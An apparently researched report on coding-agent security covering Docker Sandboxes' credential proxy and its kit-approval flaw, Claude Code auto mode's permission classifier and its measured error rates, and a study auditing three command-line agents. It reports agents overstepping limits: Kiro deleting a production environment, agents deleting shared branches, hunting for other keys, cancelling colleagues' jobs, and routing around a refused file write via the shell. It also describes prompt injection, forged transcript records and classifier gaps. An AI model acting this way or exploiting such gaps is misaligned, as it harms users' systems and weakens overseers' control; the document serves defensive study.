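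GitGuardian, a company that scans code for leaked credentials, found about 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, according to @IT's *「本番データベースが消えた」だけじゃない、AIコーディングエージェントがやらかした暴走“6選* (2026). Commits written with AI help leaked secrets at more than twice the rate of other commits. That doesn't prove that agents copied the keys out of files, because people who use agents may be less experienced or may write more software that calls paid services.

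Malware has also exploited agents' access. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software. These versions looked for agents already installed on the machine and had them search for keys. Docker's *coding agent horror stories the 29 million secret problem* notes that credential-stealing programs have long done such searches themselves. Using the agents saved the attackers some work but gave them no new access, since the malware already ran under the programmer's account.

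### How a proxy adds the key

The usual remedy is to keep the key out of the agent's environment altogether. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how this works in Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines:

1. The user stores the key on the host. Docker puts it in the Keychain on a Mac, the Credential Manager on Windows or a keyring on Linux.
2. Inside the virtual machine, the agent finds a placeholder such as `proxy-managed` where it expects the key.
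3. The agent sends a request to, say, Anthropic's API. The placeholder goes in a header, a labelled line at the top of the request that should identify the account.
4. A proxy on the host intercepts the request and checks whether the destination should receive a key.
5. If so, the proxy overwrites the header with the real key and forwards the request.

Encryption normally prevents anything between a program and a website from altering a request. Lens' *Credential Bindings*, the documentation for a similar product, explains that the agent's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which uses a temporary certificate that the sandbox generates. According to Varlock's *Docker Sandboxes*, Docker's proxy also decrypts traffic to the sites for which it adds keys. It can therefore read the prompts and source code in those requests, and it becomes part of the trusted computing base. The proxy in Claude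 Code's sandbox does not decrypt traffic.

On Linux servers without a keyring, Docker stores the key in an ordinary file under the user's home folder. An agent inside the virtual machine can't see the file unless the user shares that folder, but an agent running directly on the host can open it.

### What the proxy can't prevent

An agent that follows a hostile README's instructions to reveal the key, or carelessly commits it, now exposes only the placeholder. But the agent can still make any request that the key permits. Docker's documentation shows users how to supply the token from their existing GitHub login. If that login can delete repositories, the agent can send a request to delete one, and the proxy will add the token as it would to any other request.

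The user can partly limit which requests an agent can make with a key. According to Docker's release notes, network rules can match the path in a web address as well as the site, so a user could allow some GitHub requests and refuse others. Someone would have to write those rules for every service.

SSH keys raise the same problem. Docker gives the sandbox a connection to the program on the host that signs logins with the user's private keys. Processes in the sandbox can request signatures but can't read or copy the keys. They can still log in to any server that accepts one of the keys, if the network rules allow the connection.

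Docker also describes an incident from December 2025, when an engineer at Amazon's cloud business asked the company's Kiro agent to fix a small fault in a cost-reporting tool. Kiro had an operator's permissions and decided to delete the production environment and rebuild it, which took the tool down for 13 hours in a Chinese region. Docker sells sandboxes and has an interest in such stories, but if this account is accurate, hiding the credentials from Kiro would not have prevented the outage.

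An agent might still see the key if a service returns it in an error message that repeats the request. When users add a key through Docker's custom settings, Docker masks it in the service's replies, including in several common encodings. But Docker warns that it can't recognise a key that the service has split across separate fields.

stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists two more flaws in how Docker handled credentials, both from October 2026. In CVE-2026-105570, one check treated capital letters in a server's name as significant while the routing ignored them, so code in the sandbox could receive login tokens that Docker should have masked. In CVE-2026-105452, code could add a credential of its own to a request that already carried the user's. Some services could then accept the request under an attacker's account, along with any data in it. Prompt Armor's attack on Cowork also relied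 on an attacker's account.

### A kit that changed after approval

An attacker needed code inside the sandbox to exploit either of those flaws, but could exploit CVE-2026-136998 just by controlling a kit, which is a package that sets up an agent for Docker Sandboxes. A kit specifies the sites the agent needs, the sites that should receive a key and the header that should carry it. Before a third-party kit can use a key, Docker prompts the user to approve the credential and its destinations, and saves the answer.

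Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found that Docker then applied only part of the user's answer. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, which relays a report by BleepingComputer, later runs checked only whether the user had approved the service, such as Anthropic, and no longer compared the destination with the approved ones.

Suppose a developer approves a kit that sends an Anthropic key to Anthropic's API. The kit's publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, then releases an update that names a different server. When the developer next runs the kit, the proxy finds the approval for Anthropic, adds the real key to a request and sends it to the new server without prompting the developer. The virtual machine still isolates the agent, which never sees the key. The proxy is the confused deputy, because it has access to the key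 but takes the destination from a file that someone else can change.

Users were unlikely to notice. Docker's log showed an allowed connection but not that the proxy had added a key. Docker also runs agents without approval prompts by default, on the grounds that the sandbox, including its protection of credentials, makes most prompts unnecessary.

The flaw affected versions from 0.43.0 until 0.55.0. Thirteen built-in integrations shared the faulty code: Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. A thief with a stolen model key could run up charges on the victim's account. A stolen GitHub token could expose private source code, depending on its permissions. PCQuest reports a demonstration with a test Anthropic credential and no confirmation of widespread exploitation.

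Docker released the patch, version 0.55.0, on November 30, 2026. The proxy may now send credentials only to approved destinations. Docker lists these separately for API keys and OAuth tokens (credentials that a service issues after the user signs in), so approval for one kind doesn't cover the other. If an approval lists no destinations, Docker treats it as missing and withholds the credential.

Before the faulty code appeared, an August 2026 edition of Docker's *Manage credentials* already stated that Docker would ask for approval again if a kit requested domains that the existing approval didn't cover. A June pre-release had an optional setting that dropped credentials bound for unapproved domains when it created a sandbox, according to NewReleases' *docker/sbx-releases v0.33.0-rc3*. The later code matched approvals by service name, much as Codex CLI had once trusted a configuration entry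 because of its location, regardless of its contents.

The patch doesn't help if a key has already been stolen. Someone who ran a third-party kit on an affected version can't use the log to rule out theft, so the safe course is to revoke the key and create a new one. The patch also relies on users to read the list of destinations before they approve it. A kit that listed a hostile server from the start would still receive the key if the user approved the list.

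### Whose identity the agent uses

A proxy hides a credential from the agent, but the account behind the credential determines what it allows. Most coding agents use the programmer's own account, which takes no setup and lets every tool work as it does for the programmer. In its July analysis, Docker said the root problem is that agents have a developer's access and credentials but no limited identity to switch to.

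The programmer can instead create a separate operating-system account for the agent. The kernel then protects the programmer's private files from the agent as it would from another person using the same computer. The two accounts must still share the project folder, though. If the programmer copies keys into the agent's account, the agent can read them.

Separate accounts also don't block every route between programs on one machine. Until version 0.54.0, one way to fetch an agent's copy of a Git project from Docker Sandboxes used a network port on the host that required no login. Other local accounts could read the project and its history through that port, regardless of file permissions. Docker replaced the port with a channel restricted to the user's account. A kernel bug can also defeat the separation entirely, as SharedRoot did with the temporary accounts in Cowork's virtual machine.

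GitHub and cloud providers check the agent's token, not its account on the laptop, so the user can limit the agent there only with a credential that has fewer permissions, a short life or both. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment at Stony Brook University in which Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis planted decoy keys in 300 software packages on public registries. In the first round of 100, bots had used more than half of the keys for Amazon's cloud within a minute and all of them within 15 minutes, so a one-hour expiry alone would not have protected the keys.

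A short expiry time would have helped more with the model API keys. Bots used the OpenAI keys briefly after each upload, then stopped for weeks. About a month after the last upload, one key received 143 requests in under a day, which emptied the account. The researchers suspect that thieves had resold the keys in the meantime.

In the second round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used those to run a model at the owner's expense. This is good evidence for narrow permissions, but an agent's own model key can't be restricted in this way because the agent needs it to run the model. The finding applies better to a GitHub token that can only read one repository. Even there, the finding is about bots that collect keys in bulk, and an attacker interested in that repository might still find the token useful.

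Docker's proxy can fetch a credential from a password manager and, by default, fetches it again after 55 minutes. This interval limits how long the proxy keeps its copy, not how long the credential remains valid. If the proxy sends the credential to the wrong server, whoever controls that server can use it until it expires or the owner revokes it.

A credential could permit only what a single task requires and expire when the task ends. Combined with a proxy, such a credential would have left an attacker who exploited the Docker flaw with a token of little use. But before the agent starts, somebody has to decide what the task requires, a problem Christodorescu and colleagues left unsolved.

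## Who approves a command in Claude Code

Each action in Claude Code is judged when the agent proposes it, so nobody has to work out a task's permissions in advance. Until August 2026, the user normally did this by answering a prompt before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode since August 14. In this mode, a permission classifier evaluates the actions, and the user sees few prompts.

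Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the default on three plans on August 26 and on every plan by November 12. Unattended runs started by a script still begin in the older Manual mode.

### Approval fatigue

Users approved 93% of permission prompts in March, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August. A high rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, since most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably poor rather than dangerous. Still, users see a plan once and in ordinary prose, whereas they may have to judge a line of shell syntax after dozens of other prompts that afternoon.

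Many users turn off permission prompts for some or all commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without approval. Most of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python to run anything, which has nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips all permission prompts. For many users, then, the realistic alternative to auto mode is no review.

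### Overreach in Anthropic's own incident log

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may overreach, make an honest mistake about what a command will affect, obey a prompt injection, or pursue a goal of its own. In March the company said it did not see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. It tuned the classifier for overreach and honest mistakes because its employees had recorded real examples of both.

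One employee asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a Git project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the employee may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent got a login error and started searching configuration files for other keys. A third, told to "cancel my job", picked the job on the computing cluster with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

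In August Anthropic described similar actions that auto mode had stopped. In one case, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

### Which actions reach the classifier

The classifier judges only some of what the agent does. Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives the order in which Claude Code checks an action:

1. The user's own rules come first.
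2. If no rule settles the matter, Claude Code allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the working folder.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and network requests.

When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends broad rules that would let any program run, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, still apply. If the programmer who asked the agent to "run the tests and fix what fails" has such a rule, the agent can run the tests, read the source and edit it without classifier review.

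Anthropic exempts edits to project files from the classifier's check because each check adds a delay and a programmer can review the changes later through version control. But some project files are dangerous to change, as Pillar showed with hooks and editor tasks. The classifier therefore still checks edits to a list of protected paths, including Git's settings folder, the VS Code settings folder and Claude Code's own configuration. The list doesn't include Python environments, which Lisichkin used against Cursor.

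When Claude Code recognises a command to delete the home folder, the root directory or the working folder, it asks the user to approve it and refuses if nobody answers within two minutes. Anthropic warns that this check can miss some commands and doesn't replace a sandbox.

### What the classifier sees

The classifier is a language model that reads a shortened record of the session. The record includes the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups such as file reads) and the standing instructions in CLAUDE.md. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls. On launch day, Willison noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 whatever model the user had chosen for the agent. The default is now Sonnet 5.

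Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example with a claim that the user had already agreed. It removes tool results because hostile text usually enters a session through them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's private settings to some address, and the agent tries to do so. The classifier doesn't receive the file's text, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for this.

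Anthropic tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the explanations and results made it worse at spotting overreach. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had clearly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier has little information about the machine. If the agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that name, nothing in the classifier's input shows whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic now supplies some of the missing information in a few cases. For example, Claude Code checks for unsaved changes in a Git project before running a command that could discard them, and passes the result to the classifier.

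A separate scanner checks tool results, which the classifier never receives, for signs of prompt injection. If it finds any, it adds a warning before the agent reads the results.

### How it decides

By default, the classifier trusts the working folder and the project's remote copies that were set up when the session began. Organisations can add their own repositories, storage and domains. The classifier then applies a long list of rules against actions such as sending private data outside, changing live systems or permanently destroying files that existed before the session. The last rule covers the kind of loss the Davidovs had with their photographs, but their accident happened in Cowork, and a classifier that hadn't been given the folder's contents might not have detected the danger.

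The user can lift many of these blocks, but only with specific instructions. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion. To permit overwriting a shared branch, the user has to name the branch, and the permission normally covers a single action. The user can also add a restriction, such as "don't push". The classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation at each check, so it can be lost when the conversation is summarised. Anthropic therefore recommends a rule in the settings for any restriction that must hold.

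Auto mode gives the user's messages a great deal of weight. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of several defences for agents, tested auto mode by instructing Claude Code to propose particular calls. When the instruction was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, so the researchers had to put it in the system prompt to get a meaningful verdict. This is mostly how auto mode should behave, since the user is in charge. But people paste in text they haven't read closely, like the Anthropic employee whose pasted prompt told Claude to send out cloud credentials. Anthropic now includes sending out secrets or code among a few categories that the classifier should never approve, whatever the user says.

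An agent can also hand part of its work to a second agent, called a subagent. The subagent receives its instructions as if they came from a user, so an unauthorised task would look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, when it can still compare the task with the real user's request. It also reviews the subagent's actions as it works and its report at the end.

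### After a refusal

The refusal usually includes the rule the agent broke. Anthropic's March design adds an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. Whether the agent complies depends on the model.

After the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic described this in March as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing toward something the user wouldn't want. When no person is present to ask, Claude Code originally ended the run at either limit. It now refuses the action and lets Claude carry on. This allows long jobs to continue, but it also gives an agent under an attacker's influence more attempts. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

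*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at Gusto, a software company, contained at least one refusal. The figure comes from Gusto's own analysis, which doesn't separate refusals that prevented harm from those that needlessly interrupted work.

### Anthropic's error rates in March

The classifier works in two stages. The first is quick, answers only yes or no, and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second reads the same record and reasons before answering. Anthropic tested this arrangement on three sets of actions.

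| Test set | What counts as an error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocking a harmless call | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Allowing the action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Allowing the action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first has flagged, so it can release an action but can't catch one that has already passed. Adding it therefore lets through more harmless calls and more dangerous ones. On the 10,000 real calls, it reduced mistaken blocks from about 850 to about 40. Anthropic accepted that more overreach would be missed in exchange for an agent that programmers would be willing to use.

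Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number". That is about nine of 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a project), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the classifier finds "approval-shaped evidence" and doesn't check whether it covers the action in question. The company tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

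### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

For the August announcement, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. It paid 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused.

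| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the classifier and these testers had both reviewed every command and either could refuse it, 110 would still have got through, compared with 116 for the classifier alone. The testers refused 13.6% of the commands overall but only about 5% of the ones the classifier missed, so they mostly caught commands it would have blocked anyway.

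The study also measured fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length.

The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. Someone working on their company's live database would probably read more carefully, but would have to improve a lot on the 13.6% to match the classifier. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the 89% doesn't apply to the ambiguous requests that caused most of the misses in March.

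Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, which weakens the comparison. Vorwerck describes how Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, uses auto mode for most work but checks each call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because they include more of the work where such accidents are possible.

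Outside firms tested deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared one set of attacks with Anthropic and withheld a second. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the shared attacks, its miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the withheld set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

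Another firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so nearly all the resistance came from the models, and the test provides little evidence about the classifier. The effect of a reviewer is easier to see in Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon after the tests.

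### A test with ambiguous requests

The first independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave much worse results. The researchers wrote 128 requests that an engineer might make when looking after servers. The agent had to delete old Git branches, cancel jobs on a cluster, restart faulty services or clear out stored files. The researchers varied how clearly a request identified its target, how many items it could cover and how much damage a mistake would do.

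Each request had a fixed list of permitted targets, with forbidden ones close by. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster that also held other people's jobs with very similar names. The agent, running Sonnet 4.6, worked in isolated containers with imitation server commands. Claude Opus then judged whether each of the agent's 253 changes was safe. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

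| Actions | Total | Unsafe | Unsafe but allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the classifier | 160 | 91 | 64 (70.3%) |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 93 | 51 | 51 (100%) |
| All | 253 | 142 | 115 (81.0%) |

The classifier didn't check 36.8% of the changes because the agent made them with the file tool. Each test environment kept its records, such as a list of jobs or stored objects, in files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often edited the record instead. In one pair of actions that Ji and colleagues traced, auto mode blocked a command to cancel somebody else's job, then allowed an edit that removed the same kind of job from the list. The agent had just used another available tool and wasn't trying to get around the classifier.

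How much this matters outside the test depends on the project. On most clusters, editing a file on a laptop doesn't cancel anything. But some companies describe their servers in project files and let other software apply any change made to those files, so an edit can be as destructive as a command.

The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it judged. Its overall benefit was small. In auto mode, the agent finished 32.8% of the tasks without an unsafe action, compared with 29.7% with no checks. The difference is about four tasks, and the researchers ran each request only once.

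### Why 17% and 81% are not rival figures

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their results with Anthropic's. Anthropic's 17% comes from overreach that somebody noticed during its employees' ordinary work. Ji and colleagues' 81% comes from tasks they designed to put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. It also includes the edits that skipped the classifier. Without those edits the rate is 70.3%, which is a fairer measure of the classifier's judgement.

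The remaining gap probably exists because the classifier lacks information. To identify a job as a colleague's, it would need the list of jobs and owners, which the agent gets as a tool result and Claude Code removes from the classifier's input. Without that list, a command to cancel one of several similarly named jobs doesn't look wrong, whereas a command that sends data to a stranger's website does.

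Neither figure measures the chance of an accident in a session, which also depends on how often the agent overreaches. The April results may also be out of date for the 160 actions that the classifier judged. The classifier now runs on a newer model by default, and its rules cover commands that affect other people's jobs on a shared cluster. It still doesn't check edits to ordinary files in the working folder.

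### Ten dangerous commands

The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study with testers. If each miss were independent of the others, the chance that at least one of ten such commands gets through would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.11)^{10} \approx 69\%.$$

A classifier that stops nearly nine in ten dangerous commands will probably let at least one through if an agent proposes ten. The testers, who missed 86.4% of dangerous commands, would almost certainly let at least one through.

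The misses aren't really independent, which can help the user when the agent makes an accidental mistake. Suppose an agent proposes the same bad deletion ten times in slightly different words. If the classifier recognises that kind of deletion, it will probably block all ten, and if it doesn't, it will probably allow the first. The chance that at least one gets through is then closer to 11% than to 69%.

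An attacker benefits from the same regularity. Like the attacker Christodorescu and colleagues describe, they will look for commands that get through, and one that works will probably work again on other people's machines. They can search for as long as they like on their own copy of Claude Code, where reaching the limit of three refusals does them no harm, so the average error rate is a poor guide to how likely an attack is to succeed.

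### Better than a tired person, but not a boundary

Anthropic bases its case for auto mode on how people behave, and compared with the testers, a classifier that isn't subject to fatigue is a large improvement. But in March the company said that auto mode was arguably a step backward for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

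The case against relying on auto mode is that it can't guarantee anything. It fails Anderson's test for a reference monitor because file edits skip the classifier and nobody can verify every answer a neural network gives. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* that the AI Now Institute's 2026 attack worked against Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in its equivalent mode.

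Anthropic seems to agree. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes the company's reply to Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who had reported another attack. Anthropic reportedly said that auto mode is a convenience with a best-effort classifier, and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation and network control. This account is second-hand, but it fits what the company has published. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the mode in isolated environments, and the current documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

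The two positions conflict mainly when auto mode becomes a reason to go without a sandbox. Neither replaces the other, because auto mode's classifier can't stop a program it has allowed to start, and a sandbox can't determine whether the user wanted a particular deletion inside the project. Users may be tempted to skip the sandbox because both reduce permission prompts (sandboxing removed 84% of them in Anthropic's internal use), and auto mode is now on by default while Claude Code's sandbox is not.

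Claude Code can combine the sandbox and the classifier to control network access. In auto mode, a sandboxed command starts without network access, and Claude has to list the sites the command needs. The classifier reviews the list along with the command, and if it approves, Claude Code opens those sites for that command alone. The classifier can still approve a site it should have refused. But if the command tries to reach a site that wasn't on the list, the connection fails, even if the command looked harmless.

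## Thirteen experiments on three command-line agents

Ji and colleagues saw auto mode block a shell command and then allow a file edit with the same effect. In October 2026, Li and colleagues looked for similar gaps throughout Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They started from a list of operating-system functions, rather than known attacks, and checked which of them the agents have. They ran experiments where the documentation was inconclusive.

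### A checklist from two textbooks

The list comes from two standard textbooks and covers 116 operating-system mechanisms in 19 subsystems, including files, memory, networking, identity and time. For each mechanism, the researchers looked for a counterpart in agents' documentation, their source code and published research. For example, a system call corresponds to a tool call. A device driver corresponds to an external tool server, since both add operations that other programs can use.

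Li and colleagues treat the agent as an operating system. It divides the machine's files, processes and network connections among a main task, subagents and background jobs, all of which access the machine only through tool calls. The agent also keeps notes and settings that affect later sessions.

When the researchers call a mechanism missing, they mean that the agent has no version of its own to keep its activities apart. The operating system it runs on already has file permissions and memory limits, and a program such as a text editor doesn't need its own disk quotas. But an agent handles the user's task alongside downloaded extensions and strangers' web pages, and these often shouldn't trust each other. The researchers point to "super apps", phone apps that run other companies' small apps inside them, which have built thirteen such protections. The comparison is reasonable, but some absences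 matter much more than others, and an agent can probably manage without its own debugger.

### Five verdicts and nine double labels

Each mechanism received one of these verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent ("isomorphic") | It works much as it does in an operating system | 11 |
| Degraded | It exists, but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another route avoids | 26 |
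| Missing | The researchers found no counterpart | 65 |
| Mutated | It exists but behaves differently | 14 |
| Novel | The problem has no counterpart in operating systems | 9 |

The numbers add up to 125, not 116, because every mechanism labelled "novel" also has another label. In the full list, six of the nine novel mechanisms are also missing, two are also mutated and one is also degraded, although the caption to the paper's table of counts mentions only the overlap with "mutated". For example, agents have no quota for tokens, the units in which providers charge for a model's work, so the quota is labelled missing. The researchers also label it novel because tokens cost money. The labels overlap because the list of mechanisms comes from operating-system textbooks, so it has no separate entry for something that operating systems lack.

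Seven of the equivalent mechanisms are ordinary functions, such as reading files. The other four are protections that operate at the boundary between the agent and the host: hooks, separate memory for each process, virtual machines and sandboxes. Most of the missing mechanisms are protections that would work inside the agent, including all six kinds of resource limit.

The figure of 65 is inexact. Five of the missing entries only refer to another part of the list and have no explanation of their own. For instance, control groups, which Linux uses to limit what a set of processes can consume, appear under both isolation and resource accounting. The total would also have been different with another textbook.

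The evidence for the verdicts also varies. For 84 of them, the researchers only reasoned from the documentation and design, without running anything. Experiments tested 25 mechanisms, and published work supports the verdicts on 10, including three of the 25.

Of the 25 tested verdicts, 16 matched the analysis, seven became more precise and two changed from missing to degraded. Li and colleagues calculate that if the untested verdicts changed at the same rate, at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing. But only 13 of the tested mechanisms were initially rated missing, and two of those changed. At that rate, about 57 of the 116 would still be missing, slightly under half. Neither estimate is strong, because the researchers chose which mechanisms to test rather than sampling at random.

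### One model in three harnesses

Each run began in a new container with no route to the internet. The researchers gave the agent a task, sometimes resumed the session, and then inspected the container's files, processes and saved session data. They tested three permission modes separately: the default, a mode that accepts file edits without asking, and bypass mode, which skips all approval prompts.

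All three harnesses used the same OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol. This makes the harnesses easier to compare, but people usually run Claude Code with a Claude model and Gemini CLI with a Gemini model. The versions were Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0, and later releases may behave differently. The runs were non-interactive, so no user was present to answer a prompt or notice something odd.

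In scripted runs, a script issued fixed tool calls in place of the model. These runs show whether the harness blocks an action, regardless of whether a model would attempt it. In the other runs, the model chose its own tool calls, and the researchers repeated each combination of task, product and settings five times.

The researchers judged the results by what had changed in the container, because the tools' reports were unreliable. One tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had blocked. In another test, the researchers searched for traces of a web page and found none only because the agents' fetch tool had blocked the page. They corrected both mistakes before publication.

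Five runs are few. If an agent does something in all five, the observed rate is 100%, but the true rate could be much lower. The researchers use the Wilson interval, which keeps every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one. For a true rate $p$ and $n$ runs, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With an observed rate of 1, the lower limit is the value of $p$ that satisfies

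$$1 - p = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{n}{n + 1.96^2}.$$

For five runs, this gives $5/8.84 \approx 0.57$. An agent that does something 60% of the time would do it in all five runs about 8% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore report that they saw no exception in five runs, and never claim that a behaviour always occurs.

### A file write refused by one tool

In the first experiment, the agent had to write a harmless marker file outside its workspace. In scripted runs in bypass mode, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked the write, even when the path went through a symbolic link, a file name that points to another location. The file tools in Claude Code and Codex CLI allowed it. A shell command could write to the same place in all three products.

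When the model was in control, Gemini CLI's agent wrote the file through the shell in all five runs. In four of them, it did so after the file tool had refused. The check was in the file tool's code, so it did not apply to the shell. A limit on the process, such as a sandbox, would have covered both.

The model was following its user's instructions, not defying them, when it got around the file tool's refusal, because the task was to write that file. The experiment shows that the model could get around the refusal, but not how often a model would do so on its own initiative.

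For Claude Code and Codex CLI, the result in bypass mode mostly confirms that the mode bypasses their safeguards. In the other two modes, Claude Code's approval prompt and Codex CLI's kernel sandbox stopped the write. Li and colleagues conclude that all three products enforce boundaries per tool rather than per process. That is too broad for Codex CLI, whose sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start unless the user turns it off.

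The network experiment showed a similar gap. The agent had to fetch a page from an internal host, a machine on the private network that outsiders can't reach. Claude Code and Gemini CLI have web tools that check the address first, but in scripted runs a shell command reached the host in all three products. When the model was in control, Codex CLI's agent reached the host in all five runs, Gemini CLI's reached it in one, and Claude Code's never tried.

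The model was the same each time, so the difference probably comes from each product's instructions and tools. Codex CLI, for example, has no web tool, so the model has only the shell. The researchers did not test these explanations separately. They propose a network rule for the whole process, which the system applies when a connection opens. Checking the address alone can fail because a domain name's owner can later point the name to an internal machine.

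All three agents could also change their own settings files in bypass mode, and Gemini CLI's agent could also do so in edits mode. The Claude Code result is consistent with Anthropic's documentation, which says the agent can write to protected files without approval only in bypass mode and certain planning sessions. The researchers showed only that the agents could write the files, not that the products then adopted the new settings.

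### Notes and session records loaded without a check

In scripted runs of all three products, a note that the agent wrote in a file such as CLAUDE.md became part of the model's instructions in the next session. A note in the user's personal file loaded in every project. This feature works as intended, but the harness doesn't record why the agent wrote a note. If an agent writes one because of hostile text, the instruction can affect unrelated work in later sessions.

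Deleting the file stops the next session from loading the note from there, but a copy stays in the transcript, the saved record of the conversation. Pages that the agent fetched also stayed in the transcript in all 15 runs. The researchers recommend that harnesses record each note's source, limit the note to its task, and track its copies so that the user can delete them all.

A harness also reads the transcript when the user resumes a session. The researchers added a forged record, in the product's own format, to a saved transcript. When the session resumed, each of the three products loaded the record as a message from the user in all eight of its runs. The products ignored records in the wrong format in all 18 control runs. The harnesses therefore check a record's format but not who wrote it.

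Li and colleagues don't call transcript forgery an exploit, because the forger needs permission to change the user's files. That is fair for an outside attacker, who could do other damage with the same access, but the agent often has this access itself. In bypass mode, the agents in Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts. In Gemini CLI, a filter blocked the attempt, but only because of the form of command used in the test.

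A forged user message could be especially harmful in Claude Code's auto mode, where the permission classifier relies on the user's messages to decide what the user has authorised. The classifier might accept the forgery and treat an unauthorised action as approved. The researchers did not test this or measure whether the model obeyed the forged message. They also point out that anyone investigating an accident would be relying on a record the agent could have changed. They propose keeping a log outside the agent's reach, which the harness can add to but nobody can delete from, and checking saved sessions before they load.

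Resuming a session did not restore its permission mode in any of the three products, so a session that had run in bypass mode did not automatically regain those permissions. In Claude Code, a scheduled task survived the restart but did not run within the 200 seconds the researchers waited.

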